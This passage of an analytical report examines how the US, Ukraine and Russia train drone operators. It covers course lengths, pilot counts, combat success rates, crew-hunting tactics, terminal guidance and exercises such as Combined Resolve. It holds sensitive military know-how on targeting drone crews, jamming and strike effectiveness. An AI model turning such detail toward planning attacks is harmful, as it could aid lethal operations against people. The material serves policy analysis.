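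The surplus could disappear if a new war brought back the demand for continuous patrols. An uncrewed combat aircraft that accompanies a fighter for a few hours, known as a loyal wingman, does not need enough crews to stay in the air all day, so its crew ratio could be much lower than a Reaper's. But the Air Force would still have to count the work that its 2008 study left out, including launch, recovery and safety checks. If it kept the aircraft mostly in storage until a war, their operators would have plenty of time to train but few real missions to learn from, the opposite of the Reaper crews' problem.

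## Observation in war: drone operators in Ukraine and Russia

Most Ukrainian drone crews work within range of Russian weapons, unlike the Reaper crews, who flew from bases that their enemies could not reach. Ukraine has also had to train far more drone crews than the US Air Force did. It keeps most of its personnel figures secret, so nothing like the GAO audits exists, and outsiders rely on interviews, official announcements and the accounts of people who served.

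### From recruit to crew

*Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) gives the fullest description of Ukraine's training pipeline. Matlack and Gill wrote the paper for LSE IDEAS, a foreign-policy institute at the London School of Economics, after interviewing officers, instructors, manufacturers and the heads of training organisations in Ukraine in July 2025.

A Ukrainian recruit first spends 51 days in basic military training, which includes an introduction to attack and reconnaissance drones. Soldiers selected as operators then spend about five weeks at a drone centre, where they try several types of aircraft and begin to specialise. The General Staff prescribes roughly 70% of the course and leaves the rest to the instructors. After that, the soldier's own unit teaches its tactics and procedures. Soldiers joining the Azov Corps, for instance, get another three or four weeks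 on one kind of mission. Finally, they shadow a crew at the front, which the person in charge of this stage considers the most important part.

An Azov recruit spends about three and a half months in these stages before the shadowing begins, and the new pilot still needs supervision afterwards. In the 4th Heavy Brigade, a junior pilot joins a three-person drone section and flies under veterans. The vice-commander of the brigade's drone battalion said in Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?* that the average pilot needs about three months before flying most missions alone. At that rate, a civilian becomes an independent pilot in six or seven months, much less time than a fighter pilot needs.

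Many operators have taken a different route. Some take a civilian course before they enlist. Others never go to a drone school, including most of the pilots whom Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, met during six months with an FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. Jajcay also writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that the standard five-week course produced operators of questionable quality, who needed experience on the job to become proficient. By spring 2026, most new pilots went to a drone school first, according to Kyiv Post.

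### Who does the teaching

Ukraine had no coherent system for training drone operators before 2022. The army then grew faster than its schools could, and volunteers who already knew how to fly drones filled the gap. Matlack and Gill count more than 30 non-governmental organisations that train operators for the armed forces. A speaker quoted by Interfax-Ukraine complained that in the early years these organisations' programmes sometimes differed widely, even on basics such as take-off and landing.

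In October 2024 the government introduced a scheme to certify the schools. Certified schools can issue the certificate a soldier needs to qualify for an official military speciality as a drone crew member. The defence ministry reviews the schools regularly and sets monthly training targets.

Organisations can also apply for "critical status", which exempts their instructors from mobilisation. In return, they must train a certain number of service members for the exemptions they hold. The exemption keeps experienced instructors in the schools, whereas the US Air Force sent some of its instructors back to squadrons. The training requirement also gives schools a reason to overcount their graduates, though Matlack and Gill don't report that any school has done so.

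Manufacturers teach crews to use their products and often include the course in the price. One foreign company charges about €30,000 to train four reconnaissance pilots, on top of about €100,000 for the equipment. It also sends every employee who works in Ukraine through the army's five-week course, so that engineers meet the soldiers who will use their aircraft. *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) describes a Ukrainian company, Athlon Avia, that recruits and trains pilots. Its basic course lasts at least four weeks and covers flying, meteorology and communications.

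All these schools need instructors with up-to-date knowledge. The army expects its instructors to keep up with changes in tactics and Russian countermeasures, and to practise with experienced operators two or three days a month. Some instructors from volunteer organisations and manufacturers accompany units to the front. According to RBC-Ukraine, more instructors now serve rotations in combat units, but many in the army still distrust the training centres. In March 2026 the General Staff announced that it would stop sending recruits abroad for training, partly because the partner countries had little experience of modern warfare.

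Front-line commanders limit how long a course can be. An adviser at the Come Back Alive foundation told RBC-Ukraine that commanders want well-trained specialists but are often reluctant to release a soldier for more than a month. The adviser also said that centres cannot graduate anyone below a minimum standard. Two instructors at a state centre described a looser practice to Kyiv Post. They said that few of their students fail, but that they send some to their units with a note that these students probably need more practice.

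Simulators help fill the gap cheaply. Six developers at the Ukrainian company BAZU built one called FPV Battleground for about $50,000. It reproduces wind, changing weather and signal loss near a jammer, and the company revises it as combat pilots point out mistakes. But the simulated Russian soldiers don't yet shoot back or run for cover, so pilots have to learn elsewhere how an enemy reacts.

### What the published numbers count

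Official and private figures for Ukraine's drone operators differ by a factor of 50, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 | Drone operators trained through private and state schools in 2025 | Defence ministry |
| Over 20,000 | New and converting operators trained by one manufacturer, Skyfall, since 2023 | Skyfall, to Kyiv Post |
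| Over 250,000 | People trained in many skills by three volunteer organisations since 2022 | The organisations, to Matlack and Gill |
| About 80,000 | All service members who take part in drone operations in any way | Armed forces, in Kyiv Post |
| 25,000 to 40,000 | Pilots now flying in combat | Estimates by pilots and commanders, in Kyiv Post |

The smallest figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Scaling up the aviation personnel training system in 2025*, which doesn't define an operator. The figure is very unlikely to include everyone the country trained. If Ukraine has at least 25,000 combat pilots and trained only 5,000 replacements in a year, it could lose no more than 20% of its pilots a year without the force shrinking. The US Air Force planned to replace about 30% of its drone pilots every year, even though they weren't under fire. The ministry may have counted only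 people who passed through its newly certified network.

The number of schools is just as uncertain. At the end of 2025, the ministry counted eight certified schools and 34 institutions authorised to train specialists, of which 19 focused on drones. In *Ukraine's drone war lesson for Europe*, Kirichenko (2025) put the number of certified drone schools at over 30 by late 2024, perhaps by counting every authorised institution as certified.

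The figure of 250,000 includes people who learned engineering, navigation, mission planning or how to counter enemy drones. It comes to some 70,000 people a year from three organisations over about three and a half years, nearly as many as the armed forces employ in drone operations altogether. Many must therefore have taken short courses, gone on to other jobs or attended more than once. Matlack and Gill write elsewhere that Ukraine has trained "tens of thousands" of operators, which fits the other figures better.

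Course lengths vary because they end at different levels of skill. RBC-Ukraine reports that a person can learn to keep a drone in the air within days, while specialist courses take two to six weeks. At the state centre whose instructors spoke to Kyiv Post, qualification takes 39 days for a Mavic, a small Chinese quadcopter, and close to two months for an FPV drone. In C4ISRNET's *Of fiber optics and FPVs* (2025), a trainer with the callsign Alex, who supports pilots in Typhoon, a special drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, says it takes at least three months to bring someone from nothing to "the beginner level". The three months that the brigade's vice-commander described come after school, so they cover a different stage from Alex's.

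None of these figures shows how many experienced operators Ukraine has. Drone units were flying over 11,000 combat missions a day by March 2026, according to General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Plans to Expand Drone Forces to 165,500 by Year-End* (2026). With 25,000 to 40,000 pilots, that averages one mission per pilot every two to four days, which suggests that the number of experienced operators may matter more than the total.

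Factors other than the number of pilots therefore seem to limit many units. Crews rotate, and bad weather grounds them. Jajcay describes up to a dozen teams competing for a handful of radio frequencies and waiting up to half an hour for a free one. Another novice would add little there. The Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that flying one drone per pilot becomes a constraint when experienced pilots are few or training falls behind. Alex also reports a shortage of pilots but says motivated people are even scarcer.

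### Testing the 80% claim

Many Ukrainians who work with drones say that the crew matters more than the machine. Matlack and Gill write that the people they interviewed commonly attributed up to 80% of a mission's success to the pilot's skill, though their footnote cites only one person, the head instructor at a foreign drone manufacturer. According to Kirichenko, Maria Berlinska, who runs the training project Victory Drones, says that up to 90% of success depends on the team's training.

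Neither figure comes with a measurement to support it. Both come from people who work in training, and a manufacturer has another reason to emphasize the pilot's skill, because failed missions then reflect less badly on its drones. They may still be right that skill matters a great deal.

It's hard to say what the percentage means, but Alex's estimates allow one interpretation. He puts the success rate of the best FPV pilots at 70% to 80% and that of middling pilots at 40% to 50%, and says that for new pilots it can drop to 20%. If the best pilots succeed in 75 of 100 missions and novices would succeed in 20, skill accounts for the other 55 successes, or 73% of the best pilots' total, which is close to the claimed percentage.

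By the same reasoning, though, the battery accounts for 100% of successes, because no mission succeeds without one. A mission also needs a pilot, a working drone, a radio link and a target, so the shares add up to far more than 100%. An army deciding what to buy needs to know how many more targets it would hit with better crews and how many more with better drones.

Jajcay's record of his team's sorties covers only one team in one sector. The drone hit its target and exploded in 43% of sorties. In about 10%, it hit the target but the warhead failed. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31%, interference from other drones in at least 3%, and Ukrainian jamming without warning in about 3%. Roughly 10% failed for other reasons, including dead batteries, crashes and missed targets.

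Even if pilot error caused that entire remainder, a perfect pilot with the same proportion of faulty warheads would have raised the team's success rate only from 43% to about 51%. That seems to contradict the 80% claim, but crews can also avoid some jamming. Alex explains that the Russians lack the power and people to run their jammers all day. Operators often switch them on only after identifying a drone, so a pilot who hits the target on the first attempt may be too quick for them. To reach the 70% to 80% that Alex gives for the best pilots, Jajcay's team would have had to avoid most of its losses to jamming and interference as well as nearly all its other mistakes.

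Some of those losses were outside the crew's control. Jajcay blames commanders who ordered flights when jammers were almost certainly on. About a quarter of the drones also had faults that prevented takeoff. The success rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference, and better pilots could have done little about most of those missions.

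The best comparison between units comes from *Armies need their own drone air force flown by specialist soldiers* (2024), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. RUSI reports that the efficiency of drone operations rises from 10% to as much as 70% for some kinds of mission when a dedicated formation carries them out. The figures come from Ukrainian General Staff data that RUSI saw in February 2024, and the published account gives no further detail.

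Crew skill is only one possible cause of that difference. The RUSI study, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), also credits the layered use of different drones and good flight planning. Planners need surveys of radio signals, weather data, intelligence about air defences and knowledge of where other drones are flying. A dedicated formation can get these more easily than an infantry company, so a novice crew that joined one might get better results before it became better at flying.

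Ukraine collects data that could separate these causes. Units earn points for confirmed kills, and Army Technology describes a plan for all drone teams to enter their missions in a central database. But the published results are totals. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone force hit 53,755 Russian targets in July* (2026) reports a count by the commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, but does not break it down by crew experience. The count also omits misses, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

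The separate branch does seem to carry out more drone strikes per person than other units. It has about 15,000 of the 80,000 people in drone operations, or 19%. Syrskyi said that its grouping carried out about a quarter of the drone strikes in February 2026 (Kohanets, 2026, *Ukrainian Drones Hit 105,200 Russian Targets in February*). That would be about 40% more strikes per person, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same units. The difference is in the direction the 80% claim predicts, but it is small, and the branch may also have better equipment or more targets.

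Growth in a force can also be mistaken for an improvement in skill. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps from 4% to 33%* (2026) reports that the grouping's share of enemy losses has risen since the summer of 2025, but the share would also have risen if the grouping had simply received more people and drones.

Some units do well repeatedly in rankings. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine ranks its drone units on how deep they see* describes an official ranking of units by verified detections of valuable targets more than 15 kilometres behind the front. The 413th regiment came first in March and April and second in May. Luck is unlikely to explain three such months, but a quiet sector or longer-range drones might.

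Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* describes a competition in which 19 teams were timed as they flew through obstacles, dropped bombs, scouted and intercepted other drones. Nearly all the competitors were experienced pilots or instructors. If the army gave recent graduates the same tests, with the same drones and in the same weather, it would learn how much experience improves performance.

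The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than the 80% figure. More than 50 pilots, commanders, technicians and manufacturers spoke to Kyiv Post about training, and nearly all named combat experience as the key to skill. One trainer's hit rates and the General Staff comparison both indicate that good crews and well-organised units do much better than others. Jajcay's figures show that jamming and bad drones can prevent a good crew from using its skill.

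### Hunting the crews

If good crews are so valuable, the enemy should want to kill them. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how Russian forces use their own drones to locate Ukrainian pilots, radars, jammers and command posts, then attack them with artillery, rockets, glide bombs and drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Small groups of Russian infantry also slip between Ukrainian positions. Ukrainian crews have to search for these groups, which reveals where the crews launch their drones.

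The best-known Russian unit in this campaign is Rubicon, a drone centre that the Russian defence ministry set up in 2024. Outsiders know about it mostly from soldiers' accounts and the unit's own videos, which can't be used to calculate a casualty rate. Neither army publishes how many of its drone operators have died. Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine keeps the number and locations of its flight schools secret because Russia prioritises killing drone pilots.

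Watling, who draws on visits to Ukrainian brigades and on their data, says Russia aims to push Ukrainian drone operators further back as well as to kill them. Crews that survive by moving back can do less, because their drones can't reach as deep into Russian-held territory and fewer of them fly over the front.

Distance matters most for novices. Experienced operators routinely fly FPV drones 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Kryzhanivska, while a beginner may struggle to fly the same type even a few kilometres. If hunting forces both to move back ten kilometres, the veteran can still reach the front but the novice probably can't, so hunting reduces the number of useful operators by more than the number it kills.

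Crews are not safe if they move back, either. According to Alex, some Russian fixed-wing drones carry an FPV drone 30 to 50 kilometres before releasing it, and fibre-optic drones can now reach 25 to 30 kilometres. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) describes similar attacks on targets in the near rear. A crew there still needs batteries, food and replacement drones, which have to come by road.

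Ukraine targets Russian crews in the same way. Syrskyi said Ukrainian drones struck about 4,200 Russian pilot positions in February 2026. According to DroneXL (2026), Ukraine has also planned to change its points scheme to reward longer-range strikes, partly to encourage units to attack drone crews.

The 4,200 is a Ukrainian count of positions, not people. A strike may hit an empty dugout or kill everyone inside, and several drones may hit the same position. If Russia lost one member of its drone force per strike, the loss would be roughly 4% a month, based on a force of about 101,000 in early April. That is half the lower rate in the theory section's invented example. The true rate could be much higher or lower than 4%.

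No public study seems to examine what happens to a unit after it loses an experienced crew. Commanders' accounts give some idea of the effects, but they are anecdotal. The vice-commander estimates that a graduate who replaces a dead pilot needs about three months under supervision. Veterans in the same small section have to provide that supervision. Because they work alongside the trainee, one strike can kill both, leaving the unit without the person who would have trained the next pilot.

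Other shortages make it harder to replace drone operators. Watling reports that most Ukrainian units have been stuck on the front line since 2023, with little chance to rotate troops, train replacements or integrate newcomers. Ukraine has used drones to make up for a shortage of infantry, but the shortage also makes it easier for Russian soldiers to infiltrate, which exposes drone crews. Moving more infantry into drone units could therefore put pilots at greater risk.

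### Russia's larger force

The figure of 101,000 comes from Ukrainian intelligence. Syrskyi, who made it public, said that Russia planned to have 165,500 people in its drone force by the end of 2026, which would mean adding over 7,000 a month besides replacing losses. There is no independent count, and Ukraine has reason to stress the threat when it asks its partners for help. If the figures are right, Russia already had about a quarter more people in its drone force than Ukraine and planned to have twice as many.

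Matlack and Gill cite a far larger Russian target, reported in the US Army's journal *Military Review*, of training 1.5 million drone operators by 2030 at thousands of facilities. That is nine times the size of the force Russia planned for the end of 2026, so most of these people would presumably not be serving in drone units at any one time. Like the 250,000 in Ukraine, the target is better understood as a count of people with some training than of crews.

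Even so, a large reserve of people who can already fly drones would help Russia. It could fill places in its military courses with them and skip the basics. But the reserve would not provide the veterans who supervise a pilot's first months at the front.

Recruitment has been difficult. In January 2026 Russia began a campaign to attract students to its drone forces. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet citing the Institute for the Study of War, the contracts did not guarantee that recruits would stay in a drone unit. Students worried that the army would send them to the more dangerous assault infantry, and some were reluctant to sign.

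Russia could remove that fear by guaranteeing the posts, but it would then have fewer people to send into assaults. Watling writes that Russia increasingly depends on poorly trained infantry, which it loses in large numbers, and that this limits how much experience its units accumulate. If a student becomes a good pilot and then dies in an assault, the pilot was lost through reassignment, even if the army records an infantry death.

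These weaknesses have not prevented Russia from using drones well. Watling observes that Russia copied Ukrainian tactics and reduced Ukraine's advantage, even though its infantry got worse. Putting good people in a few drone units and having them attack the other side's crews may be enough.

### Software that finishes the attack

Both armies have a strong reason to want drones that need less skill. Ukraine has been adding terminal guidance to its FPV drones, according to *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* (Molloy, 2026), a study based on 38 interviews with Ukrainians and Australians. With terminal guidance, a drone can keep steering after it loses its radio signal, which is a common cause of failure. Hills and buildings can block the signal as an FPV drone descends towards its target, so Jajcay's colleagues sometimes aimed from above and let the drone's momentum carry it in.

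The best-known figures come from a CSIS report summarised in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to as much as 80%, and training takes only 30 minutes. The summary describes the improvement as "three- or four-fold", which fits only if the starting point is 20%.

That starting point matches the rate Alex gives for novices, and 80% is the top of his range for the best pilots. If both sets of figures are right, the software lets a beginner hit the target as often as an expert. For a pilot who already hits the target half the time, the gain would be much smaller.

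Jajcay's record gives a rough idea of whether 80% is plausible. If guidance software had saved every sortie his team lost to jamming and interference, and nothing else had changed, about 90% of the drones would have reached their targets, but faulty warheads would have reduced the success rate to 73%. In practice the software would save fewer sorties, because a jammer can cut the link before the operator has chosen a target. So 80% is possible, but it would require nearly perfect software or better drones than Jajcay's team had.

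Early results may also overstate the software's contribution if the best units get it first. Kryzhanivska points out that the American-made Hornet, a drone with AI functions, achieved its successes with the Azov Corps, which has some of Ukraine's most experienced operators. An army could measure that contribution by giving the same drones to ordinary units and comparing the units' hit rates before and after.

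Thirty minutes of training may be enough to learn how to select a target and hand over control. It can't replace the nearly two months a state centre takes to train FPV pilots, unless most of that training covers the last few seconds of flight.

The fibre-optic cable also solves the jamming problem, but it makes piloting harder. The pilot has to avoid trees, power lines and roads that might snag or cut the cable, and can't easily turn back or circle. Alex thinks crews can achieve a success rate of 40% to 50% at best with these drones. Relying on cables would increase an army's need for skilled pilots, whereas relying on terminal guidance might reduce it.

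As software takes over navigation and target recognition too, more of the crew's work happens before take-off. Someone has to plan the route around air defences and other drones, judge whether the weather is good enough, and decide what is worth attacking. Most of the targets that Jajcay's team attacked had already been hit by another weapon, usually a cheaper one. Perfect steering software would have raised the team's hit rate without making most of its missions more useful.

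Crews will need skill to cope with jamming for as long as drones use radio. In 2023, FPV drones in Ukraine mostly worked on two frequency bands, according to Molloy. By 2025 they had spread across a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side's jammers could cover all of it. Alex's job includes finding the frequencies that still work and telling the pilots. Those frequencies may change overnight, and the crew then has to swap transmitters and antennas to match.

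Repair also takes skill. Teams can sometimes fix a faulty drone with a software update, but they often have to strip it for parts. Ground robots carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. They need cleaning, new components and sometimes rebuilding after an explosion, so RBC-Ukraine's interviewees expect growing demand for people who understand both mechanics and electronics.

New missions can also raise the skill required of operators. *Interceptor Training and Employment*, a white paper from April 2026, describes a course for the P1-SUN, a drone that Skyfall makes to hunt other drones. Students need at least advanced FPV skill, and they must also learn long-range navigation and how to work as a crew. Demand for the course is high, Skyfall told Kyiv Post, and many of its students are already pilots. Each pilot who moves to interceptors leaves a vacancy in an attack crew until a school can fill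 it.

Terminal guidance could make the pilot's job easier to fill, but it would help less with filling the other crew jobs. The Unmanned Systems Forces offer recruits about two non-flying jobs for every pilot's job.

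## More drones than qualified pilots: fielding and exercise reports, 2025 to 2026

Ukraine built its training pipeline during a ground war. The US Army has had more time and money, but its small attack drones have still arrived before the pilots trained to fly them.

By mid-September 2026 the Army had fielded 10,000 of these drones and was fielding another 30,000. Colonel Merkl considered this enough to equip every squad, as Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered the Army to do by the end of the month. Because squads still lacked qualified pilots, the Army planned to shift its attention from buying drones to training soldiers, according to MeriTalk.

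Merkl's claim that every platoon could already fly the drones may be overstated. Less than a week earlier, ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills to teach the latest* (2026) quoted an unnamed Army official who said units were integrating attack drones as far down as the company, one level above the platoon. Both accounts may be right, because a platoon with one soldier who can fly a drone has the capability Merkl described, even if the other soldiers have never practised with it.

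The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to deliver several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If he and Merkl are both right, the shortage shifted from drones to qualified pilots within about a year.

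It could change back, because 40,000 drones are enough to issue to squads but not to fight a long war. Saber Junction, an exercise in Germany in August and September 2026, used about 2,000 drones, half of them expendable, according to Military Times. Ukraine sends out about 9,000 a day by Steckler's figure, so it would use up 40,000 in less than five days.

WHQR's *As small attack drones become vital in warfare* (2026) reports, however, that the Pentagon aims to buy another 300,000 drones in 2027. The Marine Corps had already given each infantry battalion 80 to 90 FPV attack drones by the end of May 2026, according to Seck's *The Dawn of the Drone Wars* (2026). Unless training speeds up as well, each delivery will widen the gap between the number of drones and the number of qualified pilots.

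### What the courses produce

The Army's new course for drone specialists seems the obvious remedy for the shortage of qualified pilots. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) describes 15 weeks of training at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, in which soldiers learn to assemble, repair and fly drones of several sizes. More than 250 people had graduated by the end of August 2026, in almost a dozen classes of about 20 to 30 soldiers each.

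Colonel Michael Gourgues, whose brigade runs the course, expected 770 graduates by the end of the year. To reach that total, the course would have to graduate about 520 people in four months, twice as many as in all the earlier classes together. About a third of the first specialists are experienced operators and repairers from older specialities. If the same is true of the 770, the Army would gain only about 510 people who are new to drones.

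Gourgues told Nieberg that recruiters send him people as fast as he can take them, and that the number of barracks beds limits his intake. *UAS facility growing, taking on new missions* (Rhen, 2026) reports that a National Guard centre in Pennsylvania will also train these specialists.

Even so, the specialists probably won't fill most of the gaps in the squads. The Army plans to have only 2,000 to 3,000 of them, and their priority is large drones that share airspace with helicopters and jets. Some will join infantry units, but ordinary soldiers can also fly the small attack drones, and most squads will have to rely on one who took a shorter course.

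The Army's three-week Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course is the most demanding of the short courses. Each team of four has an FPV pilot, a navigator, a reconnaissance-drone operator and an engineer who prepares the payload. The students choose their drones, rehearse the attack on a simulator and carry it out on a range. If they take too long, the instructors may send hostile drones after them. Their grades depend on how well they hid and whether they hit the target. Seck reports three classes of 20 to 28 soldiers since September 2025, or 60 to 84 people in total.

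Other courses are shorter still:

- The Marine Corps has six drone courses that last from two to 15 days, according to Steckler.
- The Georgia National Guard runs a 12-day operator course, which Emmons (2026), in *Georgia Guard launches new drone dominance program*, describes as a new pipeline for skilled pilots.
- The 3rd Infantry Division has taught a two-week FPV course with 50 hours on a simulator, and Air Force personnel have taken it too, according to Noonan, in *Expanding battlefield capabilities with FPV drone technology*.
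- Infantry and armour trainees get a ten-hour introduction. The Army centre that runs it says the aim is "not to turn every soldier into a certified pilot", in DefenseScoop's *As the Pentagon goes full-tilt on small UAS*.

Steckler doubts that three weeks is long enough, and cites the head of a Ukrainian school who thinks some skills can't be taught in a month. Lieutenant Colonel Wolf Amacker, who helped create the lethality course, told Seck that the tight schedule is an advantage because it imitates the pressure of combat. The pressure may well be useful, but Amacker is defending his own course, and neither he nor Steckler gives hit rates for its graduates.

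### Dozens or thousands

Trent Emeneker, a former official at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, told Defense Daily that the Army and the Marine Corps each train "dozens" of drone operators a year but need thousands.

Emeneker's "dozens" is too low a count for all of the Army's trained drone pilots. The specialist course alone had produced more than 250 graduates by August, and if every platoon really can fly attack drones, many more soldiers must have learned in their own units. "Dozens" does fit the lethality course, which Steckler says runs six times a year. With 28 students in each class, it could train at most 168 people a year. For the Marine Corps, Seck and Steckler report how many drones the battalions have and how long the courses last, but not how many people pass them.

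The other half of his claim, that the services need thousands, is easier to believe. Suppose, for illustration, that the Army issues its 40,000 drones at ten per squad and wants two pilots in each squad, so that one can be ill or on leave. It would need 8,000 pilots. If 30% of them had to be replaced every year, as the Air Force assumed for its own drone pilots, the Army would need 2,400 new pilots a year. The lethality course could supply about 7% of those. Most squad pilots will therefore have to learn in their units, where outsiders can't easily judge how good the teaching is.

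Ukraine's totals are just as uncertain. Steckler writes that Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, ten times the defence ministry's figure for operators trained through private and state schools.

Whether the Army meets its deadline depends on which course makes a pilot "qualified". It could report a qualified pilot in every squad fairly soon if 12 days of instruction were enough, but the same report would come much later if it required the three-week course.

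### Combined Resolve

The US Army has had one public test against experienced drone crews, in the April and May 2026 round of Combined Resolve, a twice-yearly exercise at Hohenfels, Germany. About 3,500 US personnel took part, mostly from an armoured brigade based in Texas. *US and Ukrainian forces went head-to-head in an exercise. Ukraine’s drones won*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Mint, is the fullest account and is based mainly on unnamed officials and one participant.

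The brigade had to attack a position held by the training ground's resident opposing force, which had help from a Ukrainian drone regiment. The brigade's armoured vehicles threw up dust, which made them easy for reconnaissance drones to find. Other drones then dropped simulated explosives on them or flew at them. The Ukrainians eliminated the brigade so quickly that the organisers had to send "destroyed" vehicles back in as new units to keep the exercise going.

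The Ukrainians were probably better pilots, but skill alone doesn't explain their win, because equipment and tactics also differed. An Army official told the Journal that the brigade had only standard electronic-warfare and counter-drone systems, and that newer brigades with the latest gear and tactics had done much better. The Americans also could not have hidden the dust by flying their own drones better.

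The scoring may also have overstated how well the drones performed. Crews rarely use live ammunition in these exercises, so an observer counts a kill when a drone hovers above a vehicle or comes close enough. In Jajcay's record of real sorties, about one in ten drones reached the target and then failed to explode.

The later part of the exercise is more informative. The troops repeated the scenario over two weeks and got better at spreading out, hiding and using electronic warfare. They presumably had much the same equipment throughout, so the improvement must have come from how they used it, although they were also getting to know the scenario. Midway through, the Ukrainians changed sides and helped the Americans attack effectively with drones. If the advantage moved with the Ukrainians, their skill must explain part of it, but the Journal's sources gave no scores from before and after the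 switch.

The exercise mainly tested whether an armoured brigade could survive drones, not whether the Army has enough people to fly them. But one participant said American operators lack experience repairing and arming drones under fire, a skill gap that none of the short courses seems likely to close.

Ukrainian drone operators also easily defeated British, Estonian and other NATO forces in the Baltic region in May 2025, according to the Journal's source, and outperformed the forces in a Swedish-led exercise in spring 2026. Three such results are unlikely to be bad luck, and they suggest that the problem is not limited to the US Army or the brigade it sent.

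In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-recognition studies, calls the result unsurprising. Ukrainian units have spent four and a half years building tacit knowledge that he thinks training in the United States cannot reproduce. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, is more hopeful about training against Ukrainians in Europe. In NDTV's *US Weapons Faced Off Against Ukraine Drones In War Drill*, he said of troops who had done it, "The change is remarkable." Both may be right if troops can learn to hide from drones within weeks but need much longer to become good drone crews.

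A future exercise could separate the effects of skill and equipment by having American and Ukrainian crews take turns using the same drones, on the same side and over the same ground.

### A pilot in every squad or a unit of specialists

In November 2025, the Army formed a 600-member experimental battalion in the 173rd Airborne Brigade to acquire this kind of knowledge. Its soldiers built their own drones, worked on resistance to jamming and tried out AI. In summer 2026, the Army decided to close the battalion after Saber Junction.

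Major General Christopher Norrie defended the closure, telling reporters that Ukraine and Russia had created drone brigades and separate forces, but the US Army wanted to "accelerate learning across all units". The Army also says the battalion will pass on its findings to the people who design future units.

Other explanations for the closure have less to do with drones. General Christopher LaNeve became acting chief of staff in April 2026, after Hegseth removed General Randy George, who had championed drones. LaNeve ordered the battalion back to airborne infantry work as part of a "back-to-basics" policy. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Army will shut down a unit in Europe* (2026) confirmed that the Army had always planned to review the battalion after the exercises, but said most people expected it to continue under George. Horowitz suggests that LaNeve may be setting his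 own priorities for the Army, which is also shifting away from Europe. If so, the closure is weak evidence of whether specialised drone units work.

Three senators and a House member, from both parties, objected to the battalion's closure in a letter on 1 September. They argued that war now changes faster than conventional units can adapt, and that closing the battalion would make it harder to learn from Ukraine. Military Times' *The Army shut down a specialized drone unit* (2026) reports that they wanted an explanation by 21 September. They asked in particular for the data and analysis behind the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers ask Army to explain why it told a military unit* (2026).

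Those data would be valuable because the Army's and the lawmakers' arguments are both plausible. A specialised unit can practise all day and keep its best people together. But it can't be everywhere, and an infantry squad that needs to see over the next hill may not have time to ask for help.

The Army's tests raise doubts about putting drones in squads. Seck (2025), in *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says*, reports on a brigade in Hawaii that had tried out small drones in exercises in the Philippines. Its commander, Colonel Dave Lamborn, said a small unit could use only so many devices. Squads already had to manoeuvre, maintain their weapons and shoot well. He thought the platoon, with about three dozen soldiers, should be the lowest level to operate its own drones. Moving drones from squads to platoons also reduced the number of batteries and charging stations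 the brigade had to distribute in the jungle.

Another reason for caution is that the lethality course trains teams of four, and a squad has about nine soldiers. A squad that attacked the way the course teaches would have about five people left for everything else. It could use a smaller crew, but then one person would have to fly, navigate and watch for the enemy, perhaps under fire.

Lamborn's judgement, from October 2025, is that of one brigade working in a jungle. Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division told the same conference that better technology could raise the limit. For now, he said, a commander loading a helicopter has to choose between ammunition and batteries. The Marine Corps has had a better experience with its loitering munitions, small weapons that circle until they find a target. Travis Bowden, who works on the programme, told Seck that Marines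 found the controls intuitive and the workload manageable. He also admitted that it is "not always a recipe for success" to hand a "flying robot bomb" to a 20-year-old who is still learning to be a rifleman.

The longest American trial of flying drones as an extra duty went badly. From about 2015 until 2025, the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, writes that helicopter crews already had too much to do and could not also deal with the drones' technical problems. A former Shadow operator told him that infantry units considered the drone a "valued asset", while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Workload was only part of the problem, because the Shadow was also old, slow to launch and limited by bad weather.

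The Army is pursuing both approaches, creating a dedicated career for a few thousand specialists and asking ordinary squads to fly attack drones. The official quoted by ABC News said that leaders still had to decide how to organise ground forces for drone warfare, and that it would take more than "adding drones to an infantry battalion". Until they decide, the Army cannot know exactly how many pilots it is short of, because putting a pilot in every squad would require roughly three or four times as many people as putting one in every platoon.

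### Eight bottlenecks

Merkl's account fits the claim that operators are the binding constraint, but it covers only small piloted drones. Steckler looked for anything that could slow the US military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his main example. He found eight bottlenecks, and the supply of trained people is only part of one.

| Bottleneck | One of Steckler's examples | His expectation in a major war |
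|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough computing power for reliable autonomy | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as aids to helicopter pilots | It would slow the early stages, then give way |
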